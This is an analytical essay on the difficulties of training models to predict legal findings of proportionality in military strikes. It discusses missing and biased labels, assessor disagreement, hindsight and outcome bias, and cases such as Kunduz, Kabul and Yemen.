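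After the 2014 war in Gaza, Israel's Military Advocate General published short accounts of closed cases. Several include a finding that, when the army decided to attack, the expected civilian harm was not excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A model that predicts approval needs *ex ante* findings of this kind as labels. But the accounts generally leave out the expected number of deaths and give little detail about the target's value, so a researcher would have labels without the most important features. Almost all the published findings on proportionality also favour the army, so a model would have few condemned attacks to learn from.

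When a military investigation finds fault, it may find only that personnel broke orders. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen in Gaza. Within days, the army announced that its personnel had misidentified the convoy and seriously violated operating procedures, and it dismissed two officers. The label for this case is "breach of orders", which doesn't show whether the personnel also broke the proportionality rule.

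### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Colonel Klein had ordered the tanker bombing near the same city six years earlier. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for American operations in the Middle East and nearby countries, published its findings in April 2016. It found that the crew and the ground commander both believed the gunship was firing at an insurgent-held site, which was about 400 metres from the hospital. Fatigue and the pace of operations contributed to the mistake. The crew had also taken off early, without the list of protected sites that included the hospital.

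CENTCOM's summary, *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike*, reports at least 30 dead and 37 injured. MSF later raised its count of deaths to 42. The commander of US forces in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement, the military's instructions on when to use force, but he did not conclude that they had committed a war crime. The investigators identified 16 people whose conduct might warrant discipline, and the punishments ranged from formal counselling to letters of reprimand, according to Bangor Daily News' *Strike on Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan* (2016).

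A single "lawful or unlawful" field can therefore hold opposite labels for the same attack, depending on whether it records a violation of the law of armed conflict ("violated") or a war crime ("no"). The war crime label is also disputed. CENTCOM reasoned that people usually reserve the term for intentional acts, but The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) quotes a Red Cross definition that includes recklessness, and notes that the Pentagon's own manual records a use of "war crime" for any violation of the law of war. Meinie Nicolai, president of Doctors Without Borders, also rejected intent as the threshold, and someone who adopted her view could change the label even if the facts of the attack stayed the same.

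The third label, for the proportionality rule itself, should be blank. The ground commander had justified the strike as self-defence, and investigators called it "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist", according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. But with no threat, there was nothing to weigh against the patients' lives. The main failure was in identifying the target. According to the American Society of International Law, the investigators said that troops had not identified the hospital as a lawful target and should have presumed it was civilian.

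### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone crew followed a white car for hours and destroyed it in a courtyard. Commanders thought the car carried explosives for another attack on the airport. The missile killed the driver, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". Journalists who visited the site found no sign of explosives, and on 17 September CENTCOM admitted the mistake. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then had the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, review the strike. Said announced in November that he had found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing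 beliefs. Surveillance video showed a child near the car two minutes before launch, but Said thought someone watching in real time could easily have missed it. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

| Question for the dataset | Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Kabul car, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attack kill civilians? | Yes, 42 by MSF's count | Yes, 10 |
| Did personnel break the law of war? | Yes, some did | No |
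| Was the expected civilian harm excessive? | No usable finding | No separate published finding |
| Did anyone face discipline? | Yes | No |

In both cases Americans attacked the wrong target, but investigators reached different legal conclusions. Both conclusions may be right, because some mistakes are reasonable and others are careless. To distinguish them, a model would need data on who checked what and when, as well as the expected deaths and target value.

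The mistakes would also have misled any forecast made before the attack. The software would have received the crews' belief that the target was a building full of insurgents or a car full of explosives, and would probably have predicted a high chance of approval. A training file that records "hospital" or "family car" instead has leakage, because it includes facts that investigators established only afterwards.

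### American records in late 2026

The Kabul strike gave new urgency to reform, according to InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation*. Studies had faulted the Pentagon for lacking a centralised approach, and in 2022 the Department of Defense planned a standardised reporting system. The 2023 instruction required the Army to run one data platform for all commands. The platform was to hold information from operations, reports from outside groups, and completed assessments and investigations with their results. No court archive offers researchers a comparable collection, although most of the results would still have concerned harm rather than legality.

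The programme also covered planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Those maps would have helped protect civilians and supplied features for a model.

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in 2025, polled the top commanders before cutting most of the programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all of them opposed ending it. Nine preferred to keep it running with 65 per cent fewer staff, while two asked to keep everything. CENTCOM wanted to retain all 16 of its specialists and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, the error behind both the Kunduz and Kabul strikes.

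The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's central office, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Drawing on an unreleased Pentagon report, Turse (2026) found in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. If assessors adopt the assistant's drafts, a model trained on their findings will partly copy the assistant.

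The cuts to the programme were still in place in the second half of 2026. In July lawmakers argued that they might be illegal (Rose 2026, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). In August the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration, but by early December there was no public sign that it had gone ahead. In September the Pentagon sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, by a Red Cross lawyer, describes the programme as a unilateral effort that civil society pushed strongly. A government can weaken a unilateral policy more easily than a treaty, and doing so can also reduce the supply of training data.

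For strikes in 2025, the Pentagon has published summaries in its annual report but no full investigations. It acknowledges 153 civilian deaths in three strikes in Yemen that April: five in Sanaa, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 near Saada. Each summary is one paragraph long and includes no view on whether the attack was lawful. Another 18 incidents, 15 in Yemen and three in Somalia, were still under assessment. *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) calls for the Ras Isa and Saada strikes to be investigated as possible war crimes.

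Even the death counts need checking by hand. The Pentagon's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured near Saada, but the paragraph below it reverses the two numbers. The total of 153 matches the table, so a program that read only the paragraph would undercount the deaths by 21. Outside groups count more victims. The Costs of War Project at Brown University attributes 208 civilian deaths in Yemen to American strikes in President Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Middle East Eye reports that the monitoring group Airwars counted at least 224.

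An important investigation of 2026 concerns a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including 123 children according to *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Within a week, an initial military inquiry had indicated that American forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A fuller investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

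Senators demanded the findings in July. In August, Senator Jack Reed complained in his office's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* that Congress still had no separate account of the strike. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) recounts an October Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the 3 November elections. There was no sign of its release by early December.

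### What 100 reviews reveal about 1,000 strikes

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, reviews 100 of them, and correctly finds 10 unlawful and 90 lawful. The other 900 strikes have no label, so the total number of unlawful strikes could be anywhere from 10, if all 900 were lawful, to 910, if none were.

In general, if r is the share of strikes reviewed and u is the share of those found unlawful, the true share of unlawful strikes lies between

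r × u and r × u + (1 − r)

With r and u both 0.1, the range is 0.01 to 0.91. Its width, 1 − r, is the share of strikes that go unreviewed, so reviewing the same 100 strikes more carefully would not narrow it.

An ordinary army is unlikely to be near the upper end, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the 900 unreviewed strikes, and the records are consistent with each of the following. If the 900 resemble the reviewed strikes, the total number of unlawful strikes is about 100. If complaints mostly concern the worst attacks and only 1 per cent of the 900 were unlawful, the total is 19. If many of the worst attacks happened where nobody could report them and 20 per cent of the 900 were unlawful, the total is 190.

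Counting every unreviewed strike as lawful makes the training data worse. Say half of the 1,000 strikes hit cities and half hit remote villages. City residents have phones, hospitals and human rights groups nearby, so 90 of the reviews concern cities and 10 concern villages. Reviewers find nine unlawful strikes in cities and one in a village, or 10 per cent of the reviewed cases in each place. With unreviewed strikes labelled "lawful", the rate becomes 9 in 500 for cities and 1 in 500 for villages. A model trained on these labels would predict that attacks on villages are one-ninth as likely to be unlawful as attacks on cities, although the difference arises only because more complaints come from cities.

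Leaving out the unreviewed strikes avoids that error, but the remaining records are still a biased sample because most reviews start after someone reports civilian deaths. Strikes with low estimates of civilian deaths therefore enter the records mainly when the estimate was wrong, and a model trained on them may learn to treat low estimates as less reliable than they are. An attack that was expected to kill fifteen civilians but killed none may never enter the records, even if the expected harm was excessive.

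The real proportions can be more lopsided than those in the example. The Pentagon said it hit more than 1,000 targets in Yemen in the spring of 2025, and its annual report covers three completed assessments and 15 open ones there. Targets and incidents are different units, but fewer than one in 50 targets appears to have led to an assessment, and none has led to a published finding on proportionality.

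### Investigators who judge their own side from a distance

Labels from military investigations can be wrong as well as missing. An American harm assessor must not have been directly involved in the strike but can work for the same command, and the commander can return a report he does not approve. In Israel, the Military Advocate General's lawyers advise on attacks beforehand, and the Advocate General decides afterwards whether to open a criminal case. The human rights group B'Tselem stopped referring complaints to the Israeli army in 2016 because it regarded the system as a whitewash.

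Such accusations can be hard to judge from outside, as with the American strike on Baghuz in March 2019. InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations, describes the strike as "subsequently covered up". An Army general who reviewed the case in 2022 found failures in reporting but no malicious intent or breach of the law of war. Both accounts are consistent with an army that does not investigate its own mistakes thoroughly. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment by the research organisation RAND, notes that accounting for harm after a strike sometimes gets lower priority than preventing it.

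Military investigators do sometimes find fault with their own forces. American investigators found violations in Kunduz, and they had access to cockpit recordings and targeting records that no outside group could have obtained.

An army could train a model on its own classified files, including the estimates and intelligence that published summaries omit. But outsiders could not check the labels, and the army's lawyers could not easily compare them with another army's. Researchers without clearance would have only the files that officials released by choice or because of a lawsuit.

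Investigators often do not visit the site of a strike. The Department of War says its assessors made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses for any of the three Yemen strikes, because the areas were contested. They used intelligence, imagery and public sources. In Kabul, the last American troops left the day after the strike. Imagery can show a collapsed apartment block but not how many families were living there, so an investigator cannot easily tell whether the estimate of six deaths was reasonable.

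Better evidence can arrive years later. The 2025 report adds a January 2018 raid in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in which eight civilians died. Assessors of that raid had witness interviews and site visits. The report also adds a teenage boy to the two civilians the Pentagon had already acknowledged killing in an April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia. Civil society groups had supplied new information about that strike, and assessors re-examined the video with new methods. A dataset therefore needs the date of each finding, and its builder should expect some recent "non-credible" labels to change.

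### Reviewing strikes at random

An army could learn much more from the same number of reviews by choosing the strikes at random. If it reviewed 100 of its 1,000 strikes this way and found 10 unlawful, the best estimate of the total would be 100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 175. If the 100 strikes were instead chosen by complaint and 10 were found unlawful, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 910. The United States tax authority also audits some returns at random to estimate how much tax people fail to pay.

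Complaints still deserve answers, so a sensible scheme would combine the two. The army would review all 100 reported strikes and a random 90 of the other 900. Each strike in the random group would stand for ten, and a model could give it ten times the weight in training. Suppose reviewers find 10 unlawful strikes among those reported and two in the random group. The estimated total is

10 + (2 × 10) = 30

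with a margin of error from about 12 to 80. That range is too wide to show whether complaints catch most of the unlawful strikes, because the 10 they caught could be more than four-fifths of the total or only an eighth. A larger random group would narrow it. Twelve unlawful examples would also be far too few to train a reliable model, and an army that breaks the rule rarely would need thousands of reviews to collect a useful number.

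Selecting strikes at random for review would require a complete list of strikes and a copy of each targeting file, saved before anyone knows the result. The 2023 instruction already directs American commanders to archive data on their operations "to the greatest extent practicable". Random selection would also include attacks that killed nobody, so a researcher could see how reviewers judge a bad decision that happened to end well.

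The main objection is that a full command investigation can take months, and an office of nine people could not conduct 90 of them. A lawyer and an officer from another command could instead judge each decision from the file alone, and order a full investigation only when they disagreed or suspected a violation. Such a review would miss errors that only a visit could reveal, such as an occupancy estimate that left out a family in the basement.

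Random selection also does not correct for reviewers who favour their own side. If reviewers recognise only half of the unlawful strikes they examine and find 10 in a random sample of 100, the sample actually contains about 20. Among 1,000 strikes, the true total would then be about 200 instead of 100. An army could estimate this error by giving some of the same files to outside lawyers with security clearance and comparing their answers with the reviewers'.

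## How far human assessors agree, and how outcomes sway them

Reviewers given the same strike file will sometimes disagree. A model trained on their findings cannot learn a shared answer where the reviewers have none, so its developers need to know how much the reviewers disagree. In studies using hypothetical attacks, experts generally understood the proportionality rule but disagreed about how much civilian harm to accept. Other experiments found that knowing how an attack turned out changes people's judgment of the decision to launch it, although the law requires reviewers to disregard what the commander could not have known.

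### Agreement on the rule but not on the number

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked people how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens (Israel Democracy Institute, *Study Reveals*).

Unlike the ordinary citizens, the academics and officers did well on what the researchers call sensitivity, meaning that their answers changed with the facts that ought to change them. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves.

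Assessors can be sensitive to the facts and still disagree. Suppose five officers consider the command post in the apartment block, and the most civilian deaths they would accept are 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20. For a more important headquarters in the same building, each would accept twice as many. All five respond sensibly to the target's value, but if six deaths were expected, three would approve the strike on the command post and four would approve the strike on the headquarters. A model could learn from their answers that a more valuable target makes approval more likely, but it could not learn a common limit, because each officer has a different one.

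Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the missing limit as a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. The team had hoped experts would supply it. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he concluded.

The Israel Democracy Institute also reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans in how far they agreed, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers were less tolerant of high civilian casualties than American officers. Daniel Statman, another of the researchers, said that Israeli officers were far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the sample were American. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what either army does in a war, but they suggest that a model trained on one country's assessors would poorly predict the judgments of another's.

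An earlier experiment points to politics as one source of disagreement. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge cases of targeted killing, in which a state uses military force against a suspected terrorist outside its territory. They tested whether the experts responded to two legally relevant facts, the expected benefit of the killing and the harm it might do to people's rights, and whether the experts' own policy preferences also affected their judgments.

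The legal experts' judgments followed the facts, but they also correlated strongly with the experts' ideology. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues had considered two explanations. Experts might read the facts differently depending on their politics, or they might read them the same way but start with different views of how many deaths are acceptable. The researchers found no sign of systematic bias in how the experts processed the facts, which favours the second explanation. For example, a hawk who would accept twelve deaths and a dove who would accept four might both halve their limits for a target half as valuable. The evidence on ideology is somewhat weaker than the evidence on the facts, because researchers can vary the facts of a case but not an expert's politics.

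The experiment also tested whether a more structured legal test would help. In one version, participants considered only whether the benefits justified the harm, as IHL requires. The other version added the earlier steps of constitutional review, such as considering whether a less harmful measure would work. Israel's Supreme Court applied these steps in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings. The results were much the same under both versions, so giving an army's reviewers a longer checklist would probably do little to bring them into agreement.

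Specialists who discuss a case together can appear to agree far more. In *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, Schmitt (2024) describes a workshop at the US Naval War College about a fictional war between two states, one of which is also fighting a militia. Military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and Britain worked through eight situations with academics. The situations involved human shields, tunnels, a militia's food distribution network and displaced command posts, among other things, and the last dealt with precautions and proportionality.

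The group's general approach to the law was clear. The group treats the fighting as two separate conflicts, because the neighbouring state helps the militia without controlling it, and works out from this which treaties and customary rules bind each side. In the group's view, attackers need not be absolutely certain about a target, and there is no fixed threshold of certainty. An object can be a military objective if it makes an "actual and discernible" contribution to military action, even a fairly small one. These points concern which rules apply and what they mean, and are compatible with the findings of De Wijze and colleagues, whose experts also understood the principle in the abstract.

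The workshop was not designed to measure agreement. Schmitt wrote up his sense of the group's approach and noted that one or more participants sometimes disagreed with the consensus. A dataset builder could take one label from each situation, but that label would not show the dissent. If the organisers had collected written answers before the discussion, the workshop would have produced more than a dozen labels for each situation and a measure of how far the participants differed.

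Because there is no agreed number, Amichai Cohen, who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's programme on national security, thinks applying the rule should focus on the process before an attack and on how the army investigates civilian harm afterwards. Reviewers may well agree more easily on whether the staff checked the occupancy data than on whether six deaths are too many, so findings about process could make better labels. But a model trained on these findings would predict whether an army had followed its procedures, and an army can follow them all and still launch an excessive attack.

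*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical sequel to the 2020 experiment, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. This somewhat resembles the reasonable commander standard, which also describes a kind of person. It is less helpful for labelling cases, because two conscientious commanders could consider the same apartment block with equal care and one might set a limit of five deaths and the other twenty.

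### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among the assessors who supply the labels limits how accurate any model can be. This limit is called the *agreement ceiling*.

Suppose 70 per cent of assessors would approve each strike in a set and 30 per cent would reject it. If an army picks two assessors at random, the chance that both approve is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both reject is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58 per cent of the time. A model predicting the verdict of one randomly chosen assessor can do no better than answer "approve" every time, and will be right 70 per cent of the time. A larger model or a longer description of the strike would not help, because the answer depends on which assessor is chosen.

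More generally, if a share q of assessors would approve a strike, then

chance that two assessors agree = q² + (1 − q)²

best possible accuracy for one assessor = the larger of q and 1 − q

For a mixed set of strikes, the ceiling is the average of the second figure across the set. It can't be calculated from the overall approval rate alone. If everyone would approve 70 of 100 strikes and nobody would approve the other 30, the overall rate is again 70 per cent, but a perfect model could get all 100 right.

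To find the ceiling, an army needs more than one independent judgment of the same strike. Even two would give a rough answer. If pairs of reviewers agree on a share A of strikes, the ceiling for predicting one of them lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A at 0.58, that is between 58 and 70 per cent. It is 70 if every strike divides reviewers in the same proportion, as in the example, and 58 if reviewers are unanimous about some strikes and evenly split on the rest. Courts rarely provide several judgments of the same strike. The two chambers in the Gotovina case contradicted each other over the shelling of Knin, but they were answering somewhat different questions.

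The ceiling also applies only if the model does not know who will judge. If seven in ten assessors always approve and the other three always reject, a model given the assessor's name will never be wrong. Less extreme but consistent differences between judges explain why Zambrano's models of single French judges did so well, and why ideology helps to forecast votes on the US Supreme Court. A commander who knew the investigator's name in advance might find such a forecast useful, but would learn a good deal about the investigator from it and very little about whether six deaths are excessive.

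### Can a model get around it?

A model could predict the share of assessors who would approve a strike, rather than the judgment of a single assessor. In the example, 0.7 would be the correct answer for every strike. The commander would learn from it that three in ten qualified people would object, which would not be clear from "approve" alone.

Enough data is hard to get. Ten assessors judging one strike give an estimate of the true share that is accurate only to within about 28 percentage points either way, and a hundred assessors narrow that to about nine. No court hears the same case a hundred times, so the labels would have to come from surveys, or from an army willing to circulate its files widely. The model would then forecast expert opinion, which may differ from what a reviewing body would find.

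The highest accuracy a model can reach is greater when it predicts a panel's majority vote than when it predicts one member's vote, because the members' individual quirks partly cancel out. The model also does not need to predict the exact share of votes. The figures below assume that members vote independently.

| Share of assessors who would approve each strike | Two assessors agree | Ceiling for predicting one assessor | Ceiling for predicting a majority of nine |
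|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.5% | 55% | 62% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The gain is large in the middle row but small in the first, where even a panel of nine is hard to predict. Real panels also deliberate, and their members often come from the same army or legal tradition, so their errors cancel out less than those of independent voters would. A panel's vote is easier to predict only because the majority outvotes the minority. The three in ten who thought the attack excessive still disagree, and they may be right.

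A third option is to have the model give a forecast only when it predicts near-unanimity among assessors. It would then be right about 95 per cent of the time on strikes like those in the last row. Such cases might make up a large share of an army's strikes. De Wijze and colleagues used dilemmas as scenarios, and experts would probably agree more often about a random sample of real strikes, many of which endanger few civilians or none. But commanders least need a forecast for those strikes, and the model would give none for the apartment block.

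A refusal to answer can still be useful if the commander takes it as a warning that competent reviewers would disagree. That would be a reason to get a second legal opinion or look for a smaller bomb. An army would have to make sure its officers did not take a refusal to mean that reviewers would have no objection.

### The Rendulic principle

Reviewers know what the attack did, which the commander did not know when deciding. The leading authority on how they should treat this knowledge is the Nuremberg ruling that cleared Lothar Rendulic over his scorched-earth retreat. His troops had destroyed homes and other buildings because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might well have been unnecessary, but they held that they had to judge the situation as it appeared to him at the time. They convicted him on other charges,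 including the killing of hostages in Yugoslavia.

The Rendulic principle requires reviewers to judge a commander on the information available at the time of the decision. Lawyers now apply it well beyond scorched-earth tactics, and the US *Law of War Manual* takes the same approach to proportionality. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that commanders may act in doubtful cases but must decide in good faith on the information available to them.

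What information counts as "reasonably available" varies greatly with the type of attack and with an army's resources for gathering intelligence. Chatham House (2018) contrasts deliberate targeting, where planners can assess the expected harm carefully, with dynamic targeting in the heat of battle. The proportionality rule applies to both. If the staff had three days to plan the strike on the apartment block, a reviewer could fault them for using old occupancy data. If rockets were already in the air and they had four minutes, the same data might have been the best they could get. A model therefore needs the time available as a feature, along with the estimate of deaths.

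Corn (2024) shows in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that criminal law follows the same principle. Wilful killing, like some other war crimes, is a result crime, so prosecutors must prove that someone died. Launching a disproportionate attack is a conduct crime, so prosecutors need not prove that any harm occurred, even though the crime's official title is "excessive incidental death, injury, or damage".

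Corn, a retired US Army lawyer, criticises what he calls "effects-based condemnations", in which observers infer a war crime from pictures of the destruction. The pictures cannot show why the commander attacked or chose that weapon, what the commander believed about the enemy, or which alternatives were feasible. Corn accepts the results of an attack as evidence, though rarely as conclusive. His position is sound, but it makes attacks hard for outsiders to judge, because the attacking army usually holds this information and may refuse to disclose it. Corn asks whether a court should ever draw an adverse inference from such a refusal.

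### What reviewers do when they know the result

People find it hard to set a known outcome aside. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), participants who learned how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely all along. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts they considered relevant. They were largely unaware of these effects and overestimated what they would have known without being told. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made.

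Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested how far knowing the results of an attack, especially harm to civilians, influences the judgment of people who review it. The participants included laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. They read short accounts of military decisions and were asked whether each decision had been proportionate and reasonable.

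Broude and Levy found a general tendency towards outcome bias, which expertise reduced somewhat. They cautiously suggest that people who have made operational decisions themselves may be less prone to it than legal experts. If they are right, armies will find it hard to choose reviewers, because officers with combat experience may be better at ignoring the death count but are also the most likely to sympathise with the commander.

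Knowing the outcome could bias a real investigator more or less than it biases someone reading a short written account. An investigator has weeks to study the targeting file and a legal duty to disregard hindsight, which could reduce the bias. But the investigator may also have watched the video of the collapse several times and met the families, which could increase it.

An older experiment, *Hindsight Wisdom* (1995), had Israeli officers evaluate six versions of two military decisions to test whether outcomes matter more when norms conflict than when they are clear. This held only for how the officers would choose to act after learning what the decision-maker had done and what had followed. The finding is still relevant to proportionality, where the norms of protecting civilians and defeating the enemy conflict by design. An officer who hears that a similar strike killed fifteen people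 may decide differently next time, even if the earlier decision was reasonable.

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments, with 2,043 participants, on how the bias works and how to reduce it. In the first, a strawberry farmer decides that the river beside her workers' lodgings will not flood this year and spends the flood-protection budget on their kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others that an unexpected downpour flooded the lodgings and killed a worker and his two children. The second group rated a flood as more likely and considered the farmer more negligent and more blameworthy, although she had made the same decision with the same information.

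Blame depended largely on this distorted sense of probability. Participants who knew about the flood thought the farmer had less reason to rule it out, so they found more fault with her. Once Kneer and Skoczeń accounted for these judgments, the outcome had no statistically significant effect of its own on blame. Judgments about probability and negligence explained only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment, however, and the deaths also affected punishment directly. If military reviewers are similar, a dataset builder should prefer findings about whether a decision was reasonable to records of reprimands and dismissals, which probably depend more on how many people died.

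The researchers tried three remedies, and the best was having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand. Having participants estimate the risk before they learned the outcome, or imagine other outcomes, helped somewhat. The effect was also much weaker when the same participants saw both versions and could reflect on whether the outcome should matter, but an investigator sees only the version that happened.

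### How later deaths enter the training data

Even when the actual number of deaths is left out of a model's inputs, it can still influence the model through the labels.

Suppose an army carries out 1,300 strikes exactly like the one on the apartment block, each with a 4 in 13 chance (about 31 per cent) of bringing down the building. The building falls in 400 strikes, which kill fifteen residents each. The other 900 kill two each, so the average is six deaths per strike. Every commander had the same information and made the same decision. Reviewers who saw only the targeting files would approve 60 per cent of the strikes.

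The actual reviewers know the results, and they approve 720 of the 900 strikes that killed two people (80 per cent) but only 60 of the 400 that killed fifteen (15 per cent), or 780 of the 1,300 strikes overall. These rates are invented, but Broude and Levy's findings suggest a difference in this direction.

If the training data included the death count, a model could learn to answer "lawful" when two people died and "unlawful" when fifteen did. It would predict the verdict correctly for 720 of the milder strikes and 340 of the collapses, an accuracy of 82 per cent. A commander could not get that accuracy before a strike, when the death count is unknown. Without the count, all 1,300 strikes look the same, and the best possible accuracy is 60 per cent.

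Removing the death count therefore fixes the obvious leak, but identical files still have opposite labels because the reviewers were swayed by outcomes that the files no longer record. In this example, the model's average forecast remains correct, at 0.60, only because the reviewers' leniency after good results happens to cancel out their severity after bad ones.

That balance disappears when an army reviews mainly the strikes that went badly. Suppose it reviews all 400 collapses but only 90 of the 900 milder strikes. Reviewers approve 60 of the collapses and 72 of the others, or 132 out of 490 (27 per cent). A model trained on these findings would predict a 27 per cent chance of approval for the apartment-block strike, even though it never received a death count. Reviewers working from the file alone would approve the strike 60 per cent of the time. The model's forecast would be accurate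 for strikes that are later reviewed under this system, but the commander cannot know beforehand whether this strike will be.

Hindsight can also make a model too lenient. If the original file is secret or lost, a dataset builder may have to take the expected number of deaths from the reviewer's report. A reviewer who knows that the building fell is likely to overestimate how foreseeable this was. If the reviewer puts the chance of collapse at 70 per cent instead of 31, the expected deaths rise from 6 to

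(0.3 × 2) + (0.7 × 15) = 11.1

The model then learns that reviewers condemn strikes with about eleven expected deaths. When a commander enters the staff's original estimate of six for an identical strike, the model treats it as much safer and scores it too high.

### Records made before the strike

Random review requires saved targeting files, which would also prevent the second error as long as nobody could alter them afterwards. Each file should record the answers to the four questions that Corn says nobody can answer from pictures. The file for the apartment block should also give the age of the occupancy data, the time available for planning, and the probability of each possible number of deaths.

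Reviewers can also use the file to apply the remedy that worked best for Kneer and Skoczeń, whose expert gave participants the correct probability. A reviewer who reads "31 per cent chance of collapse" can weigh that figure against the feeling that the collapse was bound to happen. But military planners may get the probability wrong or have reasons to understate it. An engineer from outside the command could check the figure using the building data in the file, without knowing whether the building fell.

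To keep the outcome out of the labels, the army would need to split the review in two. The first reviewer would see only the file and record a finding on proportionality, which would become the label. A second reviewer would then examine what happened, because some errors in a file can be found only from the results. If planners stated a 31 per cent chance of collapse for each of 100 strikes and 60 of the buildings came down, their method was at fault. The army could also ask the second reviewer for a finding on proportionality and compare it with the first. Over many strikes, the gap between the two findings would show how much outcomes sway its reviewers.

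Such a scheme would work least well for the most notorious attacks, because reviewers who have seen the ruins on the news cannot forget them when they read the file. It would also not help with existing records, whose reviewers knew the results from the start. Nor would it reduce reviewers' disagreement about numbers. If 60 per cent of them would approve the apartment-block strike from the file alone, a model that predicts one reviewer's decision will still be wrong at least four times in ten.

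## Systems built to assess proportionality

Researchers have published more than half a dozen programs and designs for assessing whether an attack is proportionate. None appears to have learned from the findings of courts, commissions or military investigators. Some apply a rule that their designers wrote, and others have to match answers that military or legal experts supplied.

Reported accuracy therefore means something different for each system. A program that perfectly reproduces its designer's rule will still mispredict a reviewing body's finding whenever that body disagrees with the designer.

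### Numbers that armies already use

Armies turned part of the proportionality judgment into numbers long before these programs existed. In *collateral damage estimation*, planners forecast how many civilians a strike will kill or injure and what it will damage. They consider the weapon's blast, the construction of nearby buildings and how many people are likely to be inside at the time of the strike. The estimates of two, six and fifteen deaths for the apartment block come from this process. Planners can then repeat the estimate for a smaller bomb or a different time.

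American forces have compared the result with a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from more senior officials. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), citing research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, gives the value as 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Strikes expected to exceed the value could need approval from the defense secretary or the president.

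The strike on the apartment block, with six expected deaths and fifteen at worst, would have stayed well below both values. But the cut-off doesn't depend on military advantage, so a strike expected to kill six people would pass whether the target was a command post or a single sniper. A strike expected to kill forty would go to a senior official, who might reasonably find it proportionate if the target was important enough. The cut-off determines who makes the decision, and Drinkall stresses that it is not a legal standard.

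Software can improve the estimate of harm without deciding whether the harm is excessive. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (2025) covers how to assess the harm from attacking an enemy's AI systems, an unusual kind of target. To help estimate harm, the Pentagon's civilian protection centre also developed a map layer showing the civilian environment for Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, and an AI assistant called AskSage.

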